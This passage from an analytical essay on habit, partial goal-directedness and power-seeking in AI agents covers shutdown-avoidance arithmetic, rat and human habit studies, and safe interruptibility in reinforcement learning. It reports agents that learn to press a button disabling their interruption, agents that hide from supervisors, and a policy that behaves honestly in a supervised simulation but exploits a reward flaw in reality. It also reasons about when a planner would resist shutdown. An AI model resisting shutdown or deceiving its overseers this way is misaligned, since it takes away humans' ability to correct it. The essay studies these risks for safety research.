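| 0.2 | 0.72 | 9 in 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 9 in 10 |
| 0.49 | 0.46 | 9 in 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | None (nine are tied) |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | None |

As h rises, the average probability of staying on falls steadily, but the number of goals that make staying on more likely than shutdown doesn't change until h reaches one half, when it drops to zero. When h is between about 0.44 and 0.5, the machine is more likely to shut down than to stay on, averaged over goals, even though nine goals in ten still make staying on more likely. This is because those nine make it only slightly more likely, whereas the tenth always leads to shutdown.

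The theorem is correct, but it is ordinal. It concerns only which probability is larger, so it can't measure a gradual weakening or strengthening. For example, if the habit always avoids shutdown, the count stays at nine in ten until h passes one half, then jumps to ten in ten.

The sudden change comes from a habit that singles out one outcome. Turner and Tadepalli's proofs also cover mixtures of procedures that distinguish outcomes only by their utilities. For example, a machine that sometimes maximises and sometimes picks an outcome at random remains retargetable however often it does each, and its average probability of staying on remains 0.90.

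### Many decisions

The machine keeps the same goal across many decisions but may lapse into habit at any of them. Suppose its operators try to switch it off permanently on each of 20 evenings. A fully goal-directed machine is still running at the end with probability 0.90, because a goal that favours avoiding shutdown on the first evening also favours it on the last. If the machine instead has a one-in-ten chance each evening of accepting shutdown from habit, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9^20, or about 0.11, because a single lapse ends its run.

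The opposite happens when the machine needs to act on its goal only once. Suppose it has repeated opportunities to take power permanently in a single step. Its goal favours doing so, but habit makes it pass up each opportunity with probability 0.8. The probability that it takes one of the first 20 is then 1 − 0.8^20, or about 0.99.

If nine goals in ten favour taking power, the partly goal-directed machine's probability of taking power, averaged over goals, is 0.18 with one opportunity and 0.89 with 20. A fully goal-directed machine would take power with probability 0.90 in both cases. Habit therefore reduces the probability by four-fifths when there is one opportunity, but hardly at all when there are 20.

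Most ways of gaining power take more than one step. The table compares four kinds of plan, assuming that the machine's goal favours the plan and that only a lapse can interrupt it.

| Plan | Follows the plan 9 times in 10 | Half the time | 1 time in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent step, 20 opportunities: probability of success | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.99 |
| 20 steps, any lapse ends the plan: probability of success | 0.12 | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 95 trillion |
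| 20 steps, a lapse wastes one turn: average length | 22 turns | 40 turns | 100 turns |
| 20 steps, a lapse sends it back to the start: average length | 72 turns | 2.1 million turns | About 120 trillion turns |

If the machine can retry a failed step, it needs an average of 1/0.9 attempts per step, so 20 steps take about 22 turns. Even a machine that follows its plan only half the time will finish, taking twice the minimum time on average. But if every step must succeed the first time, that machine has almost no chance of completing all 20.

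The effect of partial goal-directedness depends heavily on how much a lapse sets the agent back. Someone saving money can miss a month and carry on the next, but one careless remark may ruin a deception. An agent that often lapses is therefore much better suited to accumulating resources slowly than to carrying out a plan that a single mistake would expose.

### Lapses that are not independent

These calculations assume that lapses at different steps are independent. If lapses instead come in long spells, long plans are more likely to succeed and repeated opportunities are less dangerous. In the extreme case, the machine either follows its plan throughout or never does. If it follows the plan throughout with probability 0.9, a 20-step plan succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 0.12. But if the machine has a 0.2 chance of being in the right state, and its state is the same for all 20 opportunities,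 it takes power with probability 0.2 instead of 0.99.

The errors of AI agents provide some evidence on independence. The same arithmetic applies to errors as to habits, although an agent can make an error while still pursuing its goal. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents might have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded instead that the failure rate probably falls as a task continues.

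*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate. Agents will tend to fail early on the hard tasks, so the tasks still under way after an hour will mostly be easy, and the average failure rate across the remaining tasks will have fallen.

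The same applies if we don't know how often a particular machine lapses. Suppose half of all machines follow their plans 99% of the time and the other half 81% of the time, for an average of 90%. About 42% of the machines would complete a 20-step plan that fails after any lapse, compared with 12% if they all followed their plans 90% of the time.

Repeated attempts are not independent either. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. When an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent that has failed at a task is therefore more likely to fail on a retry than the table implies.

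Steps may also become less reliable when they are part of a longer task. Zhao tested this by giving the language model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued for another 24 steps. In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more steps had little effect. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same first steps when the chain was longer. An agent's reliability on short plans may therefore overstate its chances on long ones.

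*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the formula for independent steps with the results of 23,392 attempts at tasks by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% for tasks about four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22%. The paper attributes declines like this to errors that make further errors more likely. However, the average for all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula applied to that average gives about 34%. This suggests that some models declined more slowly than the formula predicts, so it's unclear in which direction the independence assumption is wrong.

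It is also doubtful that the probability of habit is fixed, since people and animals shift between habit and planning depending on the situation. An agent might act from habit in 95 of every 100 decisions but plan carefully in the five where it could gain power. Its overall h would be 0.95, but its h would be 0 in the five decisions that matter for power-seeking.

### How much power is worth to an agent that lapses

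Lapses affect whether the machine takes power, but also how much it benefits from power, because it can use its options well only if it acts on its goal when it chooses among them. Tarsney suggests that we could calculate the probability of particular choices by drawing each outcome's utility independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, but leaves the calculations to future work. The same assumption makes it easy to calculate what options are worth.

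As before, one option is worth 0.5 on average and the best of nine 0.9, while choosing among the nine at random gives 0.5. If the machine's later choice is goal-directed with probability g and otherwise random, having nine options is worth

0.9g + 0.5(1 − g) = 0.5 + 0.4g

This is 0.4g more than having one option. The extra value is proportional to g, and a machine that always chose at random would gain nothing. A habit of always picking the same outcome would do no better on average than choosing at random, because the goals are symmetric across outcomes. A habit that training had directed towards good outcomes would do better.

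Suppose now that gaining power also loses the machine 0.25 in value, perhaps because it uses up resources. Only machines with g above 0.625 then benefit on average, since 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. Even with unlimited options, the extra value from power can't exceed 0.5g, so a machine whose later choices are goal-directed less than half the time would still lose more than it gains on average.

The utility of "off" is random between 0 and 1, so the chance that it is below a given amount equals that amount. If the machine knows the utilities before it decides, the probability that gaining power is worth the sacrifice is therefore about 0.25 + 0.4g. That is 0.65 for a machine that will always act on its goal and 0.45 for one that will do so half the time.

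Using power may also take many steps. In this example, the machine follows its plan nine times in ten. If it needs only one goal-directed choice to reach the outcome it wants, having nine options instead of one is worth an extra 0.36. If it needs 20 such choices, and any lapse leaves it with a random outcome, the extra value falls below 0.05.

An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* generalises the idea by defining power using the policy an agent would actually follow for each goal, instead of the best possible one. It gives the example of a person who could in principle choose the winning lottery number, which nobody would normally call a power to win. Similarly, an agent may be able to reach five final states in principle but know how to reach only three. With uniform utilities, its power is 0.75, the average value of the best of three states, instead of 0.83, the average value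 of the best of five. If it acts at random, its power is 0.5.

By this definition, an agent can gain power by improving its own policy, without changing its position in the world. The appendix is mainly about agents that don't know how to reach an outcome, but the definition also covers agents that know how but fail to do so.

### Foreseeing one's own lapses

Whether an agent gives up value to gain power depends on the value it expects from that power, which may differ from the value it will get. With g = 0.5, an agent that foresees its lapses values the nine options at 0.7 on average, 0.2 more than a single option, so it won't give up 0.25 for them. If it assumes that it will always act on its goal, it values them at 0.9, 0.4 more than a single option, so it gives up the 0.25. It then loses 0.05 on average, because its lapses reduce the actual gain to 0.2.

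An agent can therefore seek power that doesn't serve its goal. Lapses reduce its real incentive to gain power, but they reduce its attempts only if it foresees them or they stop it from trying. Tarsney's agents are certain that they will keep maximising expected utility, which a partly goal-directed agent would be wrong to believe about itself, so his results describe the choices of an agent that expects no lapses.

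*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) formalizes this contrast. It studies learning agents whose executed actions can differ from the ones their policies select, for example because a supervisor overrides the agent or damage stops a robot from moving as intended. The framework also covers random exploration, and it applies in the same way to a habit that sometimes replaces the planned action.

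They find that the effect depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow it. They prove that Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nothing ever changed the agent's actions. In the nine-option example, such an agent would use the figure of 0.9, however often it lapsed.

Evolution strategies, by contrast, try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. The reward depends on what the agent actually did, so these methods account for the changes and would use the figure of 0.7. Sarsa, another learning algorithm, can do either, depending on whether it evaluates the next action the policy selects or the one the agent actually takes.

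An agent that takes these changes into account also has a reason to prevent them. Langlois and Everitt point out that it might hide from its supervisor or disable an off switch in advance. An agent that ignores the changes has no such incentive, but it also won't learn to avoid damaging itself. Foresight therefore weakens power-seeking by making power look less valuable to an agent that expects to keep lapsing, but also strengthens it by giving the agent a reason to stop lapsing.

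In the model, a machine with g = 0.5 gains 0.2 from having nine options, and would gain 0.4 if it could remove its lapses. Giving up 0.25 for the power these options provide isn't worthwhile on its own. But if the machine can also remove its lapses by giving up less than a further 0.15, it does best by doing both.

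## Habits in animals and people

In the worked model, habit controls a fixed share of the machine's decisions. In animals and people, that share varies with practice, the kind of choice and whether anything has changed. Much of the evidence comes from rats pressing levers for food.

### The outcome-devaluation test

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever triggers a practised movement. As long as the rat wants the food, both explanations predict the same behaviour. Around 1980, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson began to distinguish between the two explanations with what researchers now call the outcome-devaluation test.

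The rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If it did, the rat might stop just because each press now had a nasty result. Without the food, the rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two facts it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that it no longer wants this food. A rat that presses less is therefore acting on its goal, while one that presses as much as before is acting from habit.

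*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes the early experiments. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson tested rats that had earned 50 food rewards for single presses and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. These rats pressed less once the food had been devalued by making them ill. In experiments published in 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. After devaluation, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed significantly less than controls whose food had kept its value, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls. The rats that had earned 500 had still learned to dislike the food, since they too pressed less once pressing produced it again.

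Persistent pressing doesn't mean, then, that the rat still wants the food. It means that the food's present value isn't controlling the pressing.

The number of presses alone doesn't explain the change. Adams trained other rats to press about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Rats trained over two days still responded to devaluation, but rats trained over ten days didn't. Another group received most of its food free, with the levers withdrawn, and earned only 100 rewards by pressing. These rats also ignored devaluation, which suggests that long exposure to the food contributes to habit.

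Habit formation also depends on how rewards are scheduled. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared rats whose rewards depended on how often they pressed with rats whose rewards became available only after some time had passed. After an initial session and just 60 further rewards, only the second group ignored devaluation. Nelson's experiments suggest that habits form as the relationship between behaviour and reward becomes predictable. When he changed the size or schedule of the rewards, even extensively trained rats became sensitive to the food's value again.

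A habit can persist even when it leaves the animal worse off. In a 1998 experiment, rats pressed two levers for pellets. The experimenters then began delivering sugar solution as well, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press that lever less. Rats that had earned 360 on each went on pressing both.

This persistence has limits. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that extensively trained rats ignore devaluation only while the experimenter withholds the food, and press less once they encounter it again. Rats that have learned several actions for several rewards may also stay sensitive to devaluation despite long training, as Colwill and Rescorla found in 1985.

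### Which controller acts

Daw, Niv and Dayan gave an influential explanation of these results in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). They propose that the brain has a model-based and a model-free controller, each of which estimates the value of every action. The model-based controller searches a tree of possible futures. It predicts that pressing the lever will deliver a pellet, that the animal can then get the pellet by going to the food tray, and that eating it will be good or bad. The model-free controller stores a single number for the value of pressing the lever, with no record of which food it came from. When the food is devalued, only the model-based controller's estimate changes at once.

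The two controllers make different kinds of error. Tree search uses experience efficiently, because a single discovery about the food changes its estimate for every action that leads there. But it has to chain predictions together, and each step adds some error. Looking up a stored value adds almost no error, but stored values improve slowly because the effect of a reward passes back through the sequence of actions one step at a time. Both controllers' estimates always stay somewhat uncertain, since the world may change and old experience becomes less relevant.

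In the model, each controller has a probability distribution for Q(s, a), the chance of eventually getting a reward after action a in situation s if the animal chooses optimally afterwards. The variance of the distribution measures the controller's uncertainty. For each action, the controller with the lower variance supplies the value. The animal then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among the actions, usually but not always picking the one with the highest value. Uncertainty about the value is different from risk. If a lever is known to give a reward half the time, its value is certain even though the result of each press is not.

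Daw and colleagues simulated the lever task and found that tree search gave more certain estimates than the stored value early in training. Later, the stored value became more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but tree search remained more certain for going to the food tray, which is one step away. When the simulated rat could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, tree search remained more certain for both actions because the rat's experience was spread over more possibilities. The simulated rats therefore ignored devaluation in the same circumstances as real rats.

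The theory was designed to explain those experiments, so its match with them supports it less than a successful new prediction would. Brain lesions provide some independent evidence for two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex become insensitive to it after only moderate training.

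On this account, the habit and planning controllers both serve to get the same rewards, so habit has no goal of its own. Habit is an approximation that takes little computation and works well while conditions stay the same. The theory also predicts that unexpected changes will bring back planning, because they leave the animal with little relevant experience.

### The two-step task

The devaluation test measures whether an action is goal-directed at one moment. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) set out to measure both kinds of control over many choices. Seventeen people each did 201 trials of a two-step task. They first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to screen A 70% of the time and screen B 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. On the second screen they chose between two more symbols, each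 with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

Trials with an unusual transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose someone chooses the symbol that usually leads to pink, but lands on blue and wins money. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose the same symbol again, because a win followed it. A model-based learner now values blue more, so it becomes more likely to choose the other symbol, which usually leads to blue.

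The two methods therefore leave different signatures:

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Unusual transition, win | More likely to repeat | More likely to switch |
| Usual transition, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to switch |
| Unusual transition, no win | More likely to switch | More likely to repeat |

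The participants showed both patterns. Winning made 14 of the 17 reliably more likely to repeat their first choice, while 10 reliably took the kind of transition into account, including seven who did both. The researchers then fitted a model in which the value of each first choice is

w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The median weight on model-based values, w, was 0.39, so model-free values had a weight of 0.61. For the middle half of the participants, w ranged from 0.29 to 0.59.

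Using 0.61 as h, the probability of habit in the worked model, would be a mistake because that model switches between habit and planning from one decision to the next, whereas w blends two values within every decision. A person with w = 0.39 uses both values on every trial, rather than planning on 39% of trials and ignoring the future on the rest.

The weight also varies between studies. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, people with alcohol use disorder had an average model-based weight of 0.63, higher than the healthy volunteers of 2011. The original task gave people little incentive to plan, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes, which is one reason not to treat any single figure as a fixed human trait. A newer version of the task rewards planning more.

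In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised a more fundamental objection. They showed that a purely model-based learner can look like a mixture of the two types if it has the wrong model of the task, such as believing that an irrelevant feature of the display affects where a choice leads. They also found evidence that many participants misunderstand the task, and that people given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices. So the 61% may partly measure confusion. A confused planner is still goal-directed, and a better explanation of its situation would make it more effective, whereas the same explanation might change very little for an agent with a strong habit.

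### Trouble producing habits in people

Few people doubt that habits exist outside the laboratory. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who tries to enter his building through a door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, then notices and goes to another door. Researchers have struggled to create such habits in experiments by giving people more practice.

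The first apparent success was a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, in which 31 participants pressed keys for two kinds of snack. Some trained for one day and others for three, and then they all ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days were less sensitive to the change and kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce habits through longer training, all of which failed. In the first, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. A student acting from habit would still press the pedal for that wrist,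 but the longer training didn't make this more common. Two of the other experiments tried to replicate the snack study and also found no effect of training.

In 2022, Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated the snack experiment with more than 300 people in four laboratories (*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*). They registered their main analysis in advance. Longer training had no significant effect in any of their five samples. When they combined their data with earlier results from the same task, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). On average, both groups still acted on their goals.

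An analysis suggested that stress might explain some of the disagreement. People who reported less stress seemed to start out goal-directed and become more habitual with training, while more stressed people were already habitual after moderate training. The laboratories hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs a separate test.

These failures are good evidence that a few days of pressing keys doesn't reliably make people act out of habit. They are weaker evidence about a routine that someone has followed for twenty years. They also make it risky to assume that people stop planning after some number of rewards equivalent to the rats' 500.

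Failing the devaluation test may not prove habit either. An agent might persist because its habit is strong, its planning is weak, or it has misunderstood what changed. de Wit and colleagues argue that their results favour weak planning as the explanation for people with compulsive disorders. *Kicking the habit* (2018) found that people in some earlier experiments knew about outcomes, and that this knowledge could have controlled their apparently habitual responses. Habit may therefore have played a smaller part in those experiments than it seems.

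### Habits that store no value

The 2005 theory treats a habit as a stored estimate of reward. In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a simpler mechanism in *Habits without values*. In their model, taking an action in a situation strengthens the tendency to take it there again, whatever the result. Reward matters only indirectly, because a goal-directed controller keeps choosing the rewarded action and the repetition turns it into a habit. The habit persists after the reward is devalued because it contains no information about value.

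Besides showing the two signatures, participants in the two-step task tended to repeat their previous first choice whether or not it had led to a reward. The 2011 model treats this as a separate tendency, but in the value-free theory it is the habit, and the model-free weight measures something else.

Later work in mice supports the idea that the brain has a separate learning signal for repetition. In *Nature* in 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues reported that dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and the one expected in that situation. The mice had to make different movements in response to different sounds. By manipulating the signal, the researchers showed that it strengthens associations between sounds and movements without carrying information about reward. Their modelling showed that an animal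 can't learn to seek reward from this signal alone. A reward-based system has to find the rewarding action, which the signal then makes stable.

The theories differ about how the machine with the off switch would acquire a habit of compliance. If habits store value, the machine must have been rewarded for accepting shutdown. If they don't, it only needs to have accepted shutdown many times, perhaps because it could do nothing else. Either way, the habit can outlast the original reasons for the behaviour.

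### Acquiring things after they stop being useful

None of these experiments tested power-seeking, so their consequences for it are inferences. One inference is that habit can keep an agent seeking power after doing so no longer serves its goals. Money and status help with many different aims, so people with very different aims are likely to find acquiring them rewarding. Those are good conditions for forming a habit. A consultant who once needed every contract to support a family may keep accepting them long after the children have left home and the mortgage is paid, even though he would now rather have the time.

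In that case, instrumental convergence explains how the behaviour started but not why it continues. He no longer has the incentive, but he is still likely to take the next contract. Someone who looked only at whether power serves the agent's current goal would underestimate how much power he will acquire.

A simple habit is limited because it produces a particular response to a particular situation. The rat keeps pressing the familiar lever, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the habit would make it invent a new way to get pellets. Likewise, the consultant's habit of saying yes to clients wouldn't lead him to plan a hostile takeover.

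Stored values attached to things or situations could have wider effects. Daw and colleagues suggest that an agent may search only part of the way into the future and use a stored value for what lies beyond. They also point to evidence that animals can learn a new response to get a signal previously paired with food, even after the food has lost its value. Similarly, a person could plan carefully to get more money while relying on an outdated estimate of what money is worth. Because the planning would still be flexible, this seems a more serious route to power than repeating old movements.

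The analogy has an important limit, because surplus money doesn't make anyone ill. Rats soon press the lever less when they encounter food that has made them ill, whereas people may be much slower to correct their old estimate of what money is worth. But habits of restraint could last just as long. An official who has handed over the keys at the end of every shift for thirty years may still do so on a day when keeping them would serve his goals.

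### Decisions where power is at stake

The other inference is that an agent may be more goal-directed when power or survival is at issue than its average share of habit suggests, like the earlier example of an agent that plans in only five decisions out of 100. Everyday decisions are mostly familiar, and Wood and colleagues note that in most modern accounts, familiar contexts trigger habits directly. A chance to gain a lot of power is often unfamiliar, and the available options lead to very different outcomes. Under the 2005 theory of Daw and colleagues, those conditions favour planning.

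Even with a fixed blend of the two kinds of value, planning can determine the choice when the stakes are high. Suppose the machine gives planned values a weight of w = 0.39 and stored values the remaining 0.61, and its stored values favour accepting shutdown by 1 unit. If planning shows that staying on would be better by 1 unit, the machine accepts shutdown, because 0.61 outweighs 0.39. With the same weights, if planning shows that staying on would be better by 10 units, the machine stays on, because 3.9 outweighs 0.61. And if the situation is so new that the machine has no stored preference, even a small weight on planning is enough to determine the choice.

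This calculation holds only if the stored values stay small when the stakes rise. An agent with long experience of large rewards might have large stored values too. Feher da Silva and Hare's objection also makes 0.39 unreliable as a description of people, although the reasoning behind the calculation works for any weight above zero.

The evidence is less clear on stakes than on novelty. Daw and colleagues suggest that further search is worthwhile when its expected benefit outweighs the time or effort it takes, which would favour planning in important decisions. But threats to survival are stressful, and Pool and colleagues cite experiments in which stress made people less sensitive to devaluation. Researchers commonly induce stress by having participants hold an arm in icy water. A person in danger might therefore fall back on habit when planning would help most.

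Planning is also harder when the reward is several steps away. In the simulations, tree search remained reliable for the action next to the reward but was less reliable than stored values for the earlier action. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect planning when an agent can take power in one obvious step than when it has to begin a long sequence whose benefits are far away.

A decision can also look familiar when its outcome is new. A machine that shuts down every evening and restarts every morning is well practised at accepting shutdown, so habit may well control its response. If the operators announce one evening that they won't restart it, the switch and the request are the same as before, but the outcome is different. An agent whose planning takes over after unexpected changes might then resist for the first time after hundreds of evenings of compliance.

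## Reinforcement learners without a planning model

An agent can resist a permanent shutdown the first time its operators announce one only if it can work out what the announcement means for its goal. A model-free learner has no built-in way to work this out. The argument for instrumental convergence can still apply to such learners, because reward alone can teach them to avoid shutdown, and some networks that learned without a model turn out to plan rather than rely only on habits.

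### What Q-learning and Sarsa store

Q-learning and Sarsa are model-free. Each keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. The number estimates the total discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s. The agent usually picks the action with the highest number and sometimes tries another at random.

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then changes the entry for that action as follows:

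Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa makes a slightly different change:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in the square brackets, and γ is the discount rate. In Q-learning, the estimate uses the best entry for the new state, whatever the agent does next. In Sarsa, it uses the entry for a′, the action the agent takes next. This is why researchers call Q-learning "off-policy" and Sarsa "on-policy".

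Neither table records where an action leads, and in this respect both algorithms resemble the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong ask how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside. The designers still want it to go out, but their interventions give it a reason to stay in. Interruptions might also teach another robot to disable its off button.

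They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, instead of as something that happens to it. While the interruption lasts, a separate interruption policy chooses the actions. The policy that the agent follows overall is

θ × I(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θ × I(s)) × own policy

Here I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is an upper limit on how reliably the interruption takes effect. This has the same form as the worked model's mixture of habit and goal-directed choice, with the operators' override in place of habit.

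An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still tends towards the one that would be best without interruptions, even as θ rises to 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together. It describes a safely interruptible agent as one that learns a policy that would collect rewards optimally if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

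Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The learning rate shrinks over time, but slowly enough for the agent to correct early mistakes.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its random actions become ever rarer.

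The last condition is the reason for θ. If interruptions always took effect, the agent might never learn what would happen without them. So θ has to approach 1 gradually. For example, after n visits to a state, the rate of random actions and the chance that an interruption fails could both be proportional to 1/√n.

The first condition excludes permanent shutdown, because an agent that is off for good can't reach any other state. The theorem therefore covers a robot that somebody carries indoors and restarts, but not one that its owners scrap.

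Ordinary Sarsa isn't safely interruptible. During an interruption, its update uses the next action that the operators impose, so its table of action values reflects the reward lost to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe Sarsa, instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and they prove that it has the same guarantee as Q-learning.

### Two paths

To see the difference, suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a corridor, where going forward gives a reward of 1 and turning back gives none. The right path gives a reward of 0.8. Half the time, as the agent enters the corridor, its operators force it to turn back. The episode then ends, and the agent starts again at the fork. The example has no discounting and leaves out the agent's random actions.

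With enough experience, both algorithms learn that going forward in the corridor is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0, but they assign different values to entering it. Sarsa updates its entry for "left" towards 1 on trips when the agent goes forward and towards 0 on trips when the operators turn it back, so the entry settles around 0.5. Q-learning updates towards the higher of the two corridor values on every trip, including those the operators cut short, so its entry for "left" rises to 1.

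| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of left | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value of right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Path it learns to take | Right | Left |
| Average reward on that path | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Unlike Q-learning, Sarsa learns to avoid the interruption. Sarsa also gets more reward, because Q-learning keeps choosing a path that gives it 0.5 on average when it could get 0.8. Q-learning tolerates interruption because it systematically overestimates the reward it will receive, and it never corrects the overestimate, however many times the operators interrupt it.

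This tolerance depends on which action the agent records. Suppose it records the action it chose, "forward", even when the operators have turned it back. "Forward" then seems to yield a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its entry falls to 0.5, and Q-learning avoids the corridor too.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two agents for a million steps each in an environment where an agent can disable its own interruption. The shorter route to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends. On a longer route, it can step on a button that disables the interruption. The A2C agent, which directly adjusts a policy towards actions that earn more reward than expected, learned to press the button. The Rainbow agent, which uses a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions,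 but only after the researchers changed its code so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether learning is off-policy or on-policy. But Langlois and Everitt showed that the on-policy algorithm Sarsa can behave either way. The difference depends on whether a method's estimates take account of the changes to the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt tested four methods on the button task and on a simplified version of another task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In that task, the agent earns a small reward for drinking whisky, but its later actions become largely random, which makes the gold harder to reach.

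| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action its policy selects | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action it actually takes | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the methods did what the designers wanted on both tasks. The methods that did not account for the effect of an off switch also did not account for the effect of alcohol.

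In a third task, Langlois and Everitt gave the agent a reward with a flaw that it could exploit in both a simulation and reality. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor stopped it from doing so in reality. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Evolution strategies select policies only by their reward, so a policy can learn to deceive a supervisor without predicting what the supervisor will do.

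### When shutdown ends the episode

The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa disappears if shutdown is an ordinary part of the environment. Suppose that the left path now pays 1 in a single step, but that half the time the operators switch the agent off before it gets there. The episode ends with no reward. There is no next state, and so no next action for the algorithms to treat differently. Both updates reduce to

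Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × r

Both come to value "left" at around 0.5 and learn to go right. If the agent has never experienced a shutdown and values "left" at 1, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that value to 0.9 after one shutdown, 0.81 after two in a row and 0.73 after three, at which point the agent values "right" more.

As Leike and colleagues point out, if shutdown gives an agent zero reward, the agent has a reason to avoid it whenever it expects positive reward from continuing. If it expects negative reward, it has a reason to switch itself off. For example, a delivery robot that loses a point for every minute on the road might learn to seek out its off switch on a long route.

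So whether Q-learning is safe to interrupt depends on how its designers represent the interruption. The agent ignores the interruption if they treat it as a change to the agent's action, but learns to avoid it like any other bad result if they treat it as an event with consequences. The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also don't cover every model-free method. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. These include policy-gradient methods such as A2C, the method that learned to press the button.

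### Shutdowns that an agent has never experienced

In the example, the agent has to be shut down several times, and restarted each time with its table intact, before it learns to go right. Repeated training episodes allow this, but an agent that is permanently shut down in the outside world can't use what it learned.

A planner can avoid the left path without ever having been interrupted. If it has a map of the two paths and knows that operators switch off half the machines that go left, it can calculate that left is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and go right on its first day. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky sees this as the main limitation of Orseau and Armstrong's approach, which changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. It doesn't help with an agent that foresees an interruption and realises that it must keep running to achieve what it wants.

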